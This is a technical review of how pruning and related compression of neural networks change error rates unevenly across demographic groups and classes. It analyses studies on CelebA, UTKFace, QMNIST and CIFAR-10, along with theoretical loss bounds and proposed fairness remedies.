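Pruning widened the gender gap in total error but slightly narrowed the gender gaps in false positives and false negatives. The age gap widened on all three measures and nearly tripled in total error. Age is therefore the clearer example of pruning widening a gap, though the age gap is still much smaller than the gender gap in false negatives, most of which pruning did not cause.

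### Which images account for the new errors

Multiplying each error rate by the matching image count in ExMap gives the number of mistakes. The combined counts agree with the published total error rates, so Hooker and colleagues almost certainly used the same test set as ExMap.

| People in the image | Test images | Errors, dense | Errors, 95% sparsity | Added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 9,767 | 402 | 429 | 27 |
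| Non-blond men | 7,535 | 70 | 105 | 35 |
| Blond women | 2,480 | 473 | 664 | 191 |
| Blond men | 180 | 113 | 122 | 9 |

Nearly three quarters of the added errors are cases where the pruned models classify blond women as not blond. The 49.54% increase in false positives for men amounts to about 35 images, and the increase in false negatives for men to about 9. Hooker and colleagues do not report how much these rates vary between models, so it is hard to tell how reliable such small differences are.

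False positives here are errors on people who aren't blond, and non-blond men are 41% of the training set, almost as common as non-blond women at 44%. Hooker and colleagues nevertheless link the rise in men's false positives to the scarcity of blond men in the training data. Blond men's false negative rate rose by less than that of blond women, who are 16 times as common. One possible reason is that the dense models already missed most blond men, leaving fewer correct classifications for pruning to undo.

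Age better explains the increase in men's false positives. The false positive rate doubled for older men and hardly changed for younger men, so older men account for roughly 33 of the 35 added errors. Grey or white hair is easy to mistake for blond, and a pruned network may be worse at telling them apart. Neither this study nor its later replication tested that explanation.

The figures also don't suggest that pruning made the models rely more on gender. The pruned models called more non-blond men blond, and blond women lost more accuracy than blond men. Greater reliance on gender should have had the opposite effects. Women make up 93.2% of the people labelled blond in the test set, 94.6% of those the dense models call blond and 93.3% of those the pruned models call blond. By this measure, the dense models slightly exaggerate the link between women and blond hair, and pruning removes nearly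 all of the exaggeration. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), a later CelebA study, also found that heavy pruning can add little bias.

The effect of pruning on a misleading cue also depends on which weights it removes. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, took a ResNet-18 trained to predict hair colour on CelebA, froze its weights and learned which filters to switch off. Their method gives extra weight to images that go against the usual link between gender and hair colour, and it penalises keeping information about gender. Pruning removed about 68% of the network's parameters and raised its accuracy from 76.5% to 89.7% on a test set without the link. This version needs gender labels for the training images, but a variant that estimates them from the mistakes of a briefly trained network reached 87.5%.

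*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) also searches for a subnetwork that relies less on misleading cues. It reports that average accuracy on the hair-colour task barely changed until pruning removed about 70% of the weights. Accuracy for the group with the worst results varied more over the same range and was closest to the average when around 40% to 50% of the weights were removed.

Hooker and colleagues also quantized their models to 8 bits, which left overall accuracy at 94.65%, but their detailed subgroup figures cover only pruning. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) tested models that process both images and text, and found that common quantization methods increased a measure of reliance on misleading cues by 2.7% with 8-bit weights and 12.5% with 4-bit weights.

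### A repeat of the experiment in 2024

Boggust, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) repeated the hair-colour experiment in *Compress and Compare*, pruning ResNet-18 models to seven sparsity levels between 10% and 99%. They did this to demonstrate a visual tool, built at Apple, for comparing compressed models. The tool draws the models as a tree showing which was made from which, and lets the user sort classes or single images by how much their error rate has changed.

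At 99% sparsity, the number of errors rose by 145.5% for men and 64.9% for women, and by 96.5% for older people and 72.3% for younger people. Errors also rose more for older people in the 2020 results. The gender result differs from 2020, when total errors at 95% sparsity rose by the same proportion for men and women.

Boggust and colleagues describe the larger increase for men as a disproportionate effect on a rare class. But these increases are again relative, and the researchers don't report the underlying error rates. If their dense model had the same error rates as the 2020 model, the increases would be about 3.4 percentage points for men and 4.6 for women, so women would still have lost more accuracy.

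The repeat is also weaker evidence than the original because it used only one model per sparsity level, so chance differences in training could account for part of the result. Accuracy across the seven models ranged from 87.4% to 94.4%. The lowest is hardly better than never predicting "blond", so few engineers would deploy that model.

### Finding affected images without demographic labels

Most datasets don't have gender or age labels, and collecting them is expensive and raises privacy problems. Hooker and colleagues therefore propose an audit that needs none. It builds on the pruning-identified exemplars of the ImageNet study, which they rename compression-identified exemplars, and works as follows:

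1. Train a set of dense models and a set of pruned ones.
2. Record every model's prediction for every image.
3. Rank the images by how much the two sets disagree.
4. Give the top of the list to a person who knows the subject, to inspect or label.

The earlier definition only asks whether the most common label changes, so it can't rank images. The new score, called the taxicab distance, adds up the differences in votes:

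score of an image = sum over classes of |dense models voting for the class − pruned models voting for it|.

Suppose there are 30 models in each set. If 16 dense models and 14 pruned ones label one image blond, the most common label changes, but the score is only 2 + 2 = 4. If all 30 dense models and 16 pruned ones label a second image blond, the most common label stays the same, but the score is 14 + 14 = 28. The second image is much better evidence that pruning has an effect, but the old definition would exclude it.

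The ranking finds images that the models get wrong. At 95% sparsity, accuracy was 93.39% on all images, 60.53% on the highest-scoring 10% and 43.43% on the highest-scoring 1%. Uncommon attributes also appeared more often among the high-scoring images than in the training set. An auditor could therefore start with the 200 or so highest-scoring images, out of 19,962 in the test set, and have a fair chance of seeing which kinds of people the pruned models often misclassify.

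Boggust and colleagues tried a simpler version, sorting images by how much their error rate changed between the dense model and the 99% sparse model. Many of the top-ranked images showed people with silver hair or with hair partly hidden under headwear. This approach needs correct hair colour labels, but no gender or age labels.

As on ImageNet, many of the changes in an image's most common label are probably due to chance differences between two sets of models. Pruning to 30% sparsity had no visible effect on overall accuracy but still changed the most common label for 555 images, on which accuracy was 49.82%. Quantization to 8 bits changed it for just over 400.

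Hooker and colleagues report 8,754 images whose most common label changes at 99% sparsity, but error rates of 5.27% and 9.02% allow at most about 5,700 such images in a test set of 19,962. The published counts at high sparsity must therefore include images from outside the test set, which may also be why the CelebA figures in the ImageNet study are hard to reconcile.

Disagreement can also come from unclear labels. Two people who relabelled images for Wu and colleagues disagreed about "Blond Hair" 10% of the time, which is nearly twice the dense models' error rate. They disagreed about "Brown Hair" 28% of the time, so the line between light brown and blond may be particularly uncertain. An auditor will have to separate such cases from faces that the pruned models clearly get wrong.

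Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the audit fails on training images if every model has learned to classify them perfectly, because there is then no disagreement to measure. It also takes a lot of computation, since their version needs 60 trained models. It can only find images on which pruning changes the predictions. If all the dense and pruned models classify a blond man as dark-haired, his image gets a score of zero and goes to the bottom of the list, even though blond men are the group the models misclassify most often.

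## UTKFace: why some groups lose more when weights are removed

The CelebA experiments measured how pruning changed each group's error rates but did little to explain why it harms some groups more than others. Tran and colleagues proposed a mathematical explanation, deriving an upper limit on how much a group's training loss can rise when a network is pruned. The limit depends on the slope and curvature of the group's loss at the unpruned network's weights. They argue that both tend to be larger for small groups and for groups that the network already classifies badly.

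### Accuracy by race code

Tran and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to sort UTKFace photographs into the dataset's five race codes, then removed up to 90% of its weights, smallest first. White faces made up about 42% of the images, Black faces 19%, Asian 15%, Indian 15% and "Others" 7%. Accuracy on White faces hardly changed as more weights were removed, and it rose at high sparsity. Accuracy on "Others" was already much lower before pruning, and it dropped sharply. Tran and colleagues call this a Matthew effect, meaning that groups that start ahead gain while groups that start behind lose.

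The results are averages over 10 runs, shown only as bar charts without error bars, so it is hard to judge how much the runs differed.

In this experiment, race is both the group and the label that the network predicts, so accuracy on "Others" is the recall of one class. If pruning lowers the network's confidence on these faces, it may assign more of them to White, the most common class. White would then gain recall and "Others" would lose it, as with ImageNet's canoes and paddles. The pattern may not hold for tasks where the group is not the label, such as predicting hair colour.

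VGG-19, a larger network, gave a similar result for race. Its accuracy also became more uneven as sparsity rose when it predicted gender. Tran and colleagues describe UTKFace as balanced by gender, so group size can't be the whole explanation.

### An upper limit on a group's added loss

Let w be the dense network's weights, written as one long list, and let Δ be the change that pruning makes to them. Where pruning removes a weight, Δ is minus that weight, and everywhere else it is zero. A second-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in group a's average training loss:

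change in loss of a = g_a · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H_a Δ + smaller terms.

The gradient g_a lists the slope of the group's loss with respect to each weight. The dot product g_a · Δ multiplies each slope by the change in that weight and adds up the results. H_a is the group Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change as the weights change. The smaller terms shrink with the cube of the size of Δ.

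Two standard inequalities turn the approximation into a limit. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, and it reaches that value only if both point in the same direction. The curvature in any direction is never larger than λ_a, the largest eigenvalue of H_a, which is the curvature in the sharpest direction. Therefore

change in loss of a ≤ ‖g_a‖ × ‖Δ‖ + ½ × λ_a × ‖Δ‖² + smaller terms.

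The bars denote a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, removing three weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 gives a weight change of length 0.3. This length is the same for every group because they all share one network, so any difference between the groups' limits must come from the group gradient norm ‖g_a‖ or the curvature λ_a.

Removing more weights makes Δ longer, so every group's limit rises with sparsity. Doubling its length doubles the gradient term and quadruples the curvature term. Magnitude pruning makes Δ as short as possible for a given number of removed weights, which partly justifies this crude method. But it doesn't reduce the differences between groups' gradients and curvatures.

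Suppose that a network has a large group and a small one. Their gradient norms are 0.1 and 0.9, their largest curvatures are 2 and 8, and pruning changes the weights by a length of 0.5. Leaving out the smaller terms, the limits are

large group: 0.1 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30

small group: 0.9 × 0.5 + ½ × 8 × 0.5² = 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45.

In this invented case, the same pruning could add nearly five times as much loss for the small group.

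### Why small groups can have steep slopes

If training reaches a minimum of the overall loss, the overall gradient is zero. The overall loss is the average of the group losses weighted by group share, just as overall accuracy is the weighted average of the group accuracies, so the gradients combine in the same way. With two groups,

(share of a) × g_a + (share of b) × g_b = 0.

The two groups' gradients point in opposite directions, and the ratio of their lengths is the inverse of the ratio of the group sizes. If the shares are 90% and 10%, the smaller group's gradient is nine times as long as the larger group's, as in the example above.

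Classic pruning theory leaves out these slopes. *Optimal Brain Damage*, a pruning method from 1990, assumes that training has converged, so it sets the overall gradient to zero and scores each weight by curvature alone (Laurent, Ballas and colleagues, 2020, *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*).

To first order, pruning leaves the overall loss unchanged but moves the two groups' losses in opposite directions. If the small group is 10% of the data and its loss rises by 0.45, the large group's loss falls by 0.05, because 0.1 × 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.

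The slope could just as easily favour the small group. The limit doesn't show this because it replaces the dot product, which can be negative, with a product of lengths, which is never negative. The table continues the invented example. The weight change, the two gradients and the direction of sharpest curvature all lie along the same line, and the second row reverses the sign of the weight change.

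| Weight change | Large group (90%) | Small group (10%) | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uphill for the small group | −0.05 + 0.25 = +0.20 | +0.45 + 1.00 = +1.45 | +0.325 |
| Downhill for the small group | +0.05 + 0.25 = +0.30 | −0.45 + 1.00 = +0.55 | +0.325 |

Overall loss rises by the same amount in both rows, but the small group's added loss is nearly three times as large in the first. Because the two groups' slopes point in opposite directions, the same weight change can't bring both groups to their limits. With less curvature, the weight change in the second row would reduce the small group's loss below its level before pruning. A steep slope makes a group sensitive to weight changes, but the direction of the change determines whether its loss rises or falls.

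The theory can explain why small groups usually lose more accuracy only if pruning tends to move the weights in a direction that increases those groups' loss. One plausible reason it would, which Tran and colleagues did not test, is that features useful only for a small group may end up with small weights. The small group's gradient pushes these weights away from zero, while the large group's gradient pulls them back. Magnitude pruning would then remove them first, increasing the small group's loss.

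The size result is also limited to two groups. Tran and colleagues state this restriction in the conference version of their paper, but in another version they apply the result to any two groups in a dataset. With three groups it can fail. Suppose the groups' shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, and their slopes along one line are 0.3, −0.5 and 0. The weighted sum is 0.15 − 0.15 + 0 = 0, as it should be at a minimum of the overall loss, yet the smallest group has zero slope.

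A weaker version holds for any number of groups if all the groups except one are treated as a single group. For the 7% of UTKFace images labelled "Others", the gradient must be about 13 times as long as the combined gradient of the other 93%. But the gradients of White, Black, Asian and Indian faces can cancel one another, so this doesn't guarantee a large gradient for "Others" or a small one for White faces.

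Across the five race codes, gradient norms rose as group size fell. To test whether size was the cause, Tran and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on UTKFace with one group's images repeated 5, 10 or 20 times. Men started with a larger gradient norm than women, but theirs became smaller once their images were repeated enough times. In a second test, with nine age bands, they picked three bands at random and repeated the images of each in turn. With enough repetition, the chosen band had the smallest gradient norm of the nine.

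This is better evidence than the comparison across race codes, because the experimenters changed the group's weight in training and kept the faces the same. It supports the claim that group size affects the gradient, but it doesn't test whether repeating a group's faces in training protects its accuracy after pruning.

In the gender test, a large difference in gradient length between men and women would mean that training hadn't reached an exact minimum, where the gradients of two equal-sized groups cancel and so have equal length. The networks may not have reached such a point, partly because training also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

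### Errors, uncertainty and curvature

Size is only one source of steep slopes. Another is error. Take a classifier with two classes, where z is the network's raw score for an image, p is the probability that it derives from z, and y is the true label, 0 or 1. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, the gradient for a single image is

(p − y) × (gradient of z).

If the true label is 1, a prediction of p = 0.95 gives an error of 0.05, and a prediction of p = 0.4 gives an error of 0.6. The second image contributes twelve times as much to the group's gradient if z is equally sensitive to the weights in both cases. Averaging over the group gives

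‖g_a‖ ≤ average of |p − y| × ‖gradient of z‖.

A group of any size can therefore have a steep slope if it has many large errors. The errors again set only an upper limit on the slope, because the gradients of different images in the group may cancel out.

Tran and colleagues derive a similar limit for the curvature:

λ_a ≤ average of [p(1 − p) × ‖gradient of z‖² + |p − y| × (curvature of z)].

The factor p(1 − p) measures how close an image is to the decision boundary, where the network assigns both classes a probability of 0.5. It is 0.25 at the boundary and falls to 0.0475 at p = 0.95 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. A group whose images are often near the boundary can therefore have a sharply curved loss. This fits the intuition that a small change in the weights can flip a prediction when p is near 0.5.

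The second part of the limit again depends on the error, |p − y|. A face that the network confidently mislabels is far from the boundary, so p(1 − p) is small, but |p − y| is nearly 1. Distance from the boundary is therefore a good guide to sensitivity only for images that the network classifies correctly.

In the UTKFace results, groups with lower accuracy also had larger gradient norms, sharper curvature and images closer to the decision boundary. Tran and colleagues found the same link between gradient norm and curvature in all their experiments, and they attribute the harm to their combined effect. But five groups are too few to tell which of these related measures matters. A simpler rule, that pruning most hurts the groups on which the dense network was already least accurate, would fit the same charts.

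Some of the charts also show gradient norms after pruning. These are weaker evidence for the theory, which is about the gradients at the dense weights. If pruning makes a network worse on a group, that group's gradient will usually grow along with its errors, whatever the cause.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compared several such measures over many more categories, using a vision transformer and 50 validation images per class. Gradient norm, confidence and margin (how far a prediction is from changing) all correlated with the size of a class's "circuit", the part of the dense network that its predictions depend on. Circuit size was more strongly associated with the accuracy a class lost than any of the other measures. Adding it to the other factors improved predictions of accuracy loss for magnitude pruning to 90% sparsity, but did not clearly improve them for three models pruned with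 Wanda, another pruning method. Gradient norm may therefore be partly a proxy for how much of the network a class needs. These were object classes, though, and the result might differ for demographic groups.

### How well the limit describes real pruning

The limit can be far above the loss a group actually suffers. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its gradient and weight change are each lists of 11 million numbers. If the weight change pointed in a random direction, the dot product would typically be about 3,300 times smaller than its limit, since 3,300 is roughly the square root of 11 million. Similarly, the largest eigenvalue describes the curvature in only one of 11 million directions. Pruning does not change the weights at random, so the real figures could be much closer to the limit, but the theory does not guarantee this.

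Tran and colleagues plot gradient norms for UTKFace on a scale up to 30 and largest eigenvalues on a scale up to 2,000. For a gradient norm of 10 and an eigenvalue of 500, both well inside those ranges, even a weight change of length 0.1 gives a limit of 3.5 (1.0 + 2.5). A model that assigns each of the five races a probability of one fifth has a loss of only 1.61. With values like these, the limit is too high to predict a group's loss, though it might still rank the groups correctly.

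The Taylor expansion is also reliable only for small changes in the weights, and removing 90% of them is unlikely to be a small change. Laurent and colleagues tested how much this matters for overall loss by using Taylor expansions to choose which weights to remove from networks trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images, at sparsities above 95%. Dividing the pruning into as many as 140 steps, and recalculating the expansion at each one, kept the loss far lower than pruning in a single step. A group's gradient and curvature in the dense network may similarly be of little use for predicting how its loss changes in the later stages of heavy pruning.

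The theory also doesn't cover fine-tuning, because it assumes that the surviving weights keep their old values. If fine-tuning changes them, Δ must include those changes, and its length may not increase with sparsity.

In Laurent and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning removed most of the damage from pruning and most of the differences between methods. With a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, magnitude pruning raised the error rate by 74 percentage points before fine-tuning, and the best second-order method raised it by 21. After fine-tuning, both were within about 0.2 points of the dense network. The rank correlation between the change in loss just after pruning and the final increase in error was only 0.20 for this network and 0.27 for another, where 1 is a perfect match. They did not look at separate groups, but if group losses behave similarly, a theory of the damage before fine-tuning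 is of little use for predicting which groups are worse off at the end.

Fine-tuning alone can also affect categories unequally. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, fine-tuning a dense network changed class accuracies with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Pruning to 70% sparsity as well gave a standard deviation of 5.7 points. If an experiment compares a fine-tuned pruned network with a dense one that wasn't fine-tuned, changes that seem to come from pruning could therefore come from the extra training.

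Newer theory about ordinary training suggests one way that a short fine-tuning run after pruning could harm small groups. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) analyse a majority and a minority that differ in size and variance. They find that standard training can produce a model that mostly captures the majority's features, and that the model which uses all the data well can be very close to that one. They also prove that learning the minority's features takes at least a certain amount of extra training. If fine-tuning after pruning works the same way, a short run might restore the majority's accuracy first and leave the minority's loss in place. This is a conjecture, because their analysis doesn't cover pruning.

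Another difficulty arises when a network fits its training images almost perfectly. Then p is close to y for every image, so every group's gradient is close to zero, even if the small group's is still nine times as long as the large group's. The curvature limit becomes tiny too. The expansion would then predict that light pruning would barely increase training loss for any group, even if the network makes many more mistakes on one group's new images.

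The gradient norms that Tran and colleagues report are not close to zero. Either their networks did not fit the training images this closely, or the gradients were computed on other images. In the second case, the cancellation argument wouldn't apply, because training balances the gradients only on the training images.

### Extending the theory beyond pruning

Fioretto, one of Tran's co-authors, later applied the same limit to another way of simplifying networks. In *Disparate Impact on Group Accuracy of Linearization for Private Inference*, Das, Romanelli and Fioretto (2024) studied networks that classify encrypted images. Encryption greatly slows the ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, so engineers replace many of a network's ReLUs with linear functions. Without ReLUs or similar operations, a network could draw only straight boundaries between classes.

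On an artificial dataset, a network with all its ReLUs had an accuracy of 99.3% overall and 93.0% on the smaller class. With half of them replaced, overall accuracy fell only to 99.0%, but accuracy on the smaller class fell to 88.0%. The simpler network could not follow the curved boundary between the classes as closely, and its own boundary cut further into the smaller class.

On UTKFace, accuracy on White faces again barely fell. With the cruder of the two methods for replacing ReLUs, accuracy on "Others" fell nearly to zero at the most extreme setting. Das and colleagues also made a version of CIFAR-10 that kept 90% of the images in five classes and 10% in the other five. Accuracy fell more on the classes with fewer images, which is useful evidence about the effect of group size because CIFAR-10 normally has the same number of images in every class. However, the experiment tested replacing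 ReLUs rather than removing weights.

The limit fits ReLU replacement less well than it fits pruning. If a network's ReLUs were replaced but its weights stayed the same, the weight change would be zero, and so would the limit, but the loss would still rise. Das and colleagues acknowledge this and say the actual relationship between group size, the number of replaced ReLUs and lost accuracy is still an open question.

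Another experiment supports the claim that the same disturbance can affect groups very differently. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that changing a few critical neurons, which can be identified by the size of either their gradients or their weights, can greatly alter accuracy on minority groups while hardly affecting majority groups. The paper interprets this difference as a sign that a small set of neurons memorises the minority examples, while majority examples depend on the whole network.

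Later methods for fairer compression tend to keep the curvature term and drop the slope. *FairLRF* (2025) estimates the effect of removing a weight on each group as half the group's curvature for that weight times the weight squared. *FairCompressAgent* (2026) starts from the full expansion, including the sign of the slope term, but also ranks weights by curvature alone. Dropping the slope simplifies the calculation, but the slope term can raise one group's loss while lowering another's. *FairCompressAgent* evaluates the groups again after fine-tuning rather than relying on the ranking to establish fairness.

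### When age is the group and race is the label

In one experiment, Tran and colleagues used different attributes for the group and the label. A small network with two convolutional layers and three further layers predicted race, and they compared its accuracy across age groups.

| Sparsity | Overall accuracy | Gap between best and worst age group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54.6% | 17.9 points |
| 50% | 54.5% | 18.6 points |
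| 70% | 52.9% | 15.2 points |
| 90% | 55.9% | 13.4 points |

Here the gap narrows by 4.5 points between 30% and 90% sparsity, and overall accuracy is slightly higher at 90%. This counts against the broader claim that heavier pruning makes accuracy more unequal, and it comes from the experiment most similar to the CelebA studies. It doesn't contradict the mathematics, because the limit on a group's loss can rise without the loss itself rising.

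The network in this experiment performs poorly, given that always predicting "White" would score about 42%. Figures for the dense network are missing, so no group's excess accuracy gap can be calculated. The four gaps also don't fall steadily, and there is no measure of variation between runs, so part of the decline may be chance.

Their other fairness results also report only the gap in the pruned network, part of which may be inherited from the dense one.

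### Training the groups to have equal loss

If steep slopes and sharp curvature make a group vulnerable, a remedy is to make them equal across groups. Tran and colleagues first propose minimising the overall loss under two conditions for every group a:

‖g_a‖ = ‖g‖ and λ_a = λ,

where g and λ are the gradient and largest curvature for the whole dataset. Calculating these for each group at every step of training is very slow. Since both depend on error, they replace the two conditions with a simpler one:

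loss of group a = loss on the whole dataset.

The method adds a penalty for each group whose loss differs from the overall loss, and adjusts the weights on these penalties during training. In a dense network trained on UTKFace, the method also made the groups more similar in gradient norm and in distance from the decision boundary.

The simpler rule ran more than ten times as fast as the full one, with mixed results. For gender on UTKFace, the accuracy gap between the two classes was 2.3 points with the simple rule and 4.6 with the full one. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the simple rule did worse, with overall accuracy of 79.5% instead of 85.7% and a gap between the best and worst digits of 19.7 points instead of 12.7. Neither rule came close to equalizing accuracy across nine age bands on UTKFace, where it still ranged from about 10% to more than 80%.

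Engineers can apply the equal-loss rule to the dense network, the pruned network or both. In tests of ResNet-50 on UTKFace, where race or age was both the group and the label, all three options improved on ordinary pruning. Applying the rule after pruning often gave a smaller gap than applying it before, especially at high sparsity. Accuracy fell by a similar amount with and without the rule. But the gaps for race were still large, at roughly 40 to 55 points in the charts.

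The rule is less successful in the experiment with age groups and race labels, which gives exact figures. Each cell below shows overall accuracy, followed by the accuracy gap between the best and worst age groups.

| When the rule applies | 30% sparsity | 50% sparsity | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 54.6%, 17.9 | 54.5%, 18.6 | 52.9%, 15.2 | 55.9%, 13.4 |
| Before pruning | 53.9%, 18.9 | 55.7%, 19.0 | 52.9%, 17.4 | 54.0%, 23.8 |
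| After pruning | 53.8%, 17.2 | 53.2%, 16.1 | 49.7%, 16.3 | 47.2%, 5.0 |
| Before and after | 52.5%, 17.0 | 54.1%, 14.4 | 50.8%, 15.6 | 48.4%, 7.3 |

Applying the rule only before pruning widened the gap at every sparsity level, and at 90% sparsity the gap was 10.4 points wider than with no remedy. This is a problem for the theory, which implies that pruning should damage groups more equally if they are more equal in the dense network. Apparently, either heavy pruning undid any balance the rule had created, or the rule had created little balance in this network.

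Applying the rule after pruning cut the gap at 90% sparsity from 13.4 points to 5.0, but overall accuracy fell by 8.7 points, from 55.9% to 47.2%. The best age group's accuracy must have fallen too, from at least the overall 55.9% to at most 52.2%, which is the new overall accuracy plus the 5-point gap. The worst group may not have gained, since its accuracy was between 42.5% and 55.9% without the rule and between 42.2% and 47.2% with it. At 70% sparsity, all three versions left a wider gap than using no rule, and none raised overall accuracy.

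These figures don't fit the claim in NC State's news release, *Researchers Show How Network Pruning Can Skew Deep Learning Models*, that the remedy essentially returned a pruned model to its accuracy before pruning, though that may be true of some of the larger networks. Das and colleagues had better results using a similar penalty on networks with fewer ReLUs. Accuracy improved across all groups, with little harm to the largest ones. They applied the penalty during fine-tuning, when the simplified network also learned to imitate the original one, and this imitation may have helped.

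The equal-loss rule compares each group with the rest of the dataset, not with its own results in the dense network. If one group's faces are harder to classify, training can satisfy the rule by making the model perform worse on everyone else. A group can also fall well below its accuracy in the dense network without penalty if the other groups fall by a similar amount.

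## Class size, task difficulty and the choice of pruning method

The gradient explanation from the UTKFace experiments predicts the largest losses for small groups and for groups with many errors. If small group size were the only cause, training on equal numbers of images from every group would stop pruning from widening gaps. Researchers can easily test this with object classes, by choosing datasets whose classes are equal in size or by shrinking some classes on purpose. Most of the results below therefore concern objects, digits and letters. Only a handwriting test and two recent studies of vision transformers concern people.

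### A regression on almost a million class results

In *Prune Responsibly*, Paganini (2020) trained four kinds of convolutional network on datasets of small images, including digits, letters, clothing and animals. Each network went through 20 rounds of pruning that each removed 20% of what remained, leaving about 1% of the weights at the end. After each round, Paganini either fine-tuned the surviving weights or reset them to their initial values and retrained them. The experiments covered seven ways of choosing what to remove and produced 120,906 models and 949,298 results for single classes.

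Paganini then fitted a regression to predict each class's accuracy after pruning. In simplified form, it is

accuracy = 1.24 × (class's share of images − average share) − 0.024 × (pixel entropy) + other terms.

The other terms cover sparsity, the class's accuracy in the dense model, the dataset, the network and the pruning method. Pixel entropy, a proxy for the difficulty of a class, measures how varied the pixel values are, from 0 bits for a blank image to 8 bits if all 256 brightness levels are equally common.

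In a task with ten classes, a class with 5% of the images instead of 10% has a predicted accuracy 6.2 points lower. One extra bit of entropy lowers predicted accuracy by 2.4 points. Both estimates are more than 40 standard errors from zero. The regression controls for accuracy before pruning, so the size effect means that a small class ends up less accurate than a large class that started out equally accurate.

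This is good evidence that class size matters, but the regression has no term combining class size with sparsity. Its estimated penalty for small classes is the same at 20% sparsity as at 99%, so it doesn't test Paganini's claim that small classes fall further behind as sparsity rises. It does combine sparsity with dense accuracy, and that term suggests that accuracy gaps narrow as sparsity rises. A one-point lead in dense accuracy predicts a lead about 0.28 points smaller at 90% sparsity than at zero. One likely reason is that the data include many networks pruned at random or almost to nothing, and a network that has collapsed does badly on every class.

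The estimate for class size also depends on a few datasets, because several of the others have classes of equal or nearly equal size. The most uneven is probably EMNIST, which has 62 classes of handwritten digits and letters. Some of its rarer letters look like more common characters, as the letter O looks like the digit 0, so class size and difficulty are hard to separate in this dataset. Pixel entropy is also a weak measure of difficulty, because a plain object on a busy background has high entropy but may be easy to recognise.

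### Weight pruning and filter pruning in the same regression

Four of Paganini's seven methods remove whole channels, which is closely related to filter pruning, and the other three remove single weights. The published coefficients can be used to predict accuracy in a fine-tuned network at 90% sparsity, for a class that the unpruned network classifies with 90% accuracy. Of the methods compared here, removing the smallest weights across the whole network gives the highest predicted accuracy. Removing the smallest weights layer by layer gives a predicted accuracy about 6 points lower. Removing the channels with the smallest weights lowers it by about 20 points relative to the best method, which is hardly better than removing channels at random (22 points lower).

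Channel pruning thus reduces accuracy much more at the same sparsity. But the regression has no interaction term between pruning method and class size, so it can't show whether channel pruning also spreads a given loss less evenly.

Paganini suggests choosing between methods by plotting sparsity against the gap between the best and worst classes. An engineer would first discard networks below a minimum accuracy, then any that another network beats on both sparsity and gap. For a network trained on MNIST digits and a minimum accuracy of 98%, the remaining networks came from more than one channel-pruning method. Someone who valued a small gap 100 times as much as sparsity would pick a network at about 68% sparsity.

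### Handwriting by students and employees

Paganini's only results about people come from QMNIST, a version of the MNIST digits that records who wrote each one. The writers were high school students and two groups of employees at NIST, the US standards agency. Paganini pruned a small network to 98.6% sparsity, which left about 800 weights, and accuracy fell from about 97% to 78%.

Average accuracy fell by similar amounts for the three groups, but it fell far more for some individuals. Accuracy on one writer's digits dropped from 100% to 47.7%. Chance probably accounts for some of that drop, because this writer is an extreme case among hundreds, each with 34 to 134 digits.

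Pruning reduced accuracy more on slanted handwriting than on upright handwriting. Paganini fitted a line for each group relating accuracy to slant. The groups' average losses were similar, but for perfectly upright digits the lines predicted a fall of 20.3 points for the students, compared with 13.4 and 15.2 points for the two groups of employees. The students' digits were more upright on average, which would have partly offset their larger loss. The lines have no margins of error, so the difference is only suggestive.

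### Measuring gaps between classes of equal size

Good, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, removed class size as a cause by using datasets with the same number of images in every class. They measured how far each class is from the average with the

normalized recall balance = (recall of the class − overall accuracy) / overall accuracy.

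In an example from Good and colleagues, a dense model has a recall of 90% on one class and 70% on another, so its accuracy is 80%. Pruning lowers the recalls to 70% and 50% and the accuracy to 60%. The gap between the classes stays at 20 points, but the normalized balance grows by a third in magnitude for both classes, from 10/80 (1/8) to 10/60 (1/6) for the better class and from −1/8 to −1/6 for the worse one. They justify the relative measure by noting that with two classes, a recall of 50% is no better than guessing.

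To summarise a whole model, they fit a straight line through the origin that predicts each class's balance after pruning from its balance before. The slope of the line is

slope = sum of (balance before × balance after) / sum of (balance before)².

A slope above 1 means classes below the average fall further below it and classes above the average move further ahead. A slope between 0 and 1 means classes move closer to the average. Classes that started far from the average get more weight, which stops tiny initial differences from dominating the result.

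Good and colleagues trained 30 dense models for each combination of network and dataset, pruned each one to five compression ratios and fine-tuned the pruned models. The table shows the results for magnitude pruning of ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, on CIFAR-10. The last column multiplies the slope by pruned accuracy over dense accuracy to remove the effect of lower overall accuracy. The dense accuracy is 89.3%, which they report in an appendix.

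| Compression ratio | Sparsity | Accuracy | Published slope | Slope for gaps in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 89.7% | 0.928 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 75% | 89.3% | 0.953 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 90% | 88.1% | 1.057 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 95% | 85.8% | 1.239 | 1.19 |
| 50 | 98% | 78.7% | 1.791 | 1.58 |

Light pruning narrows the accuracy gaps and heavy pruning widens them, so gaps can widen even when no group is under-represented. The 99% confidence intervals for the slope are below 1 at ratios 2 and 4 and above 1 at the other three ratios.

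Falling accuracy explains only part of the increase. At a ratio of 50, dividing by a lower accuracy inflates the slope by about 13%, but the gaps in percentage points still grow by 58%. A class that started 10 points below the average would typically end up 15.8 points below it, an excess accuracy gap of 5.8 points, compared with 10.4 points below at 90% sparsity. The effect on these equal-sized classes is therefore small until accuracy falls noticeably.

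### When a low slope doesn't mean smaller gaps

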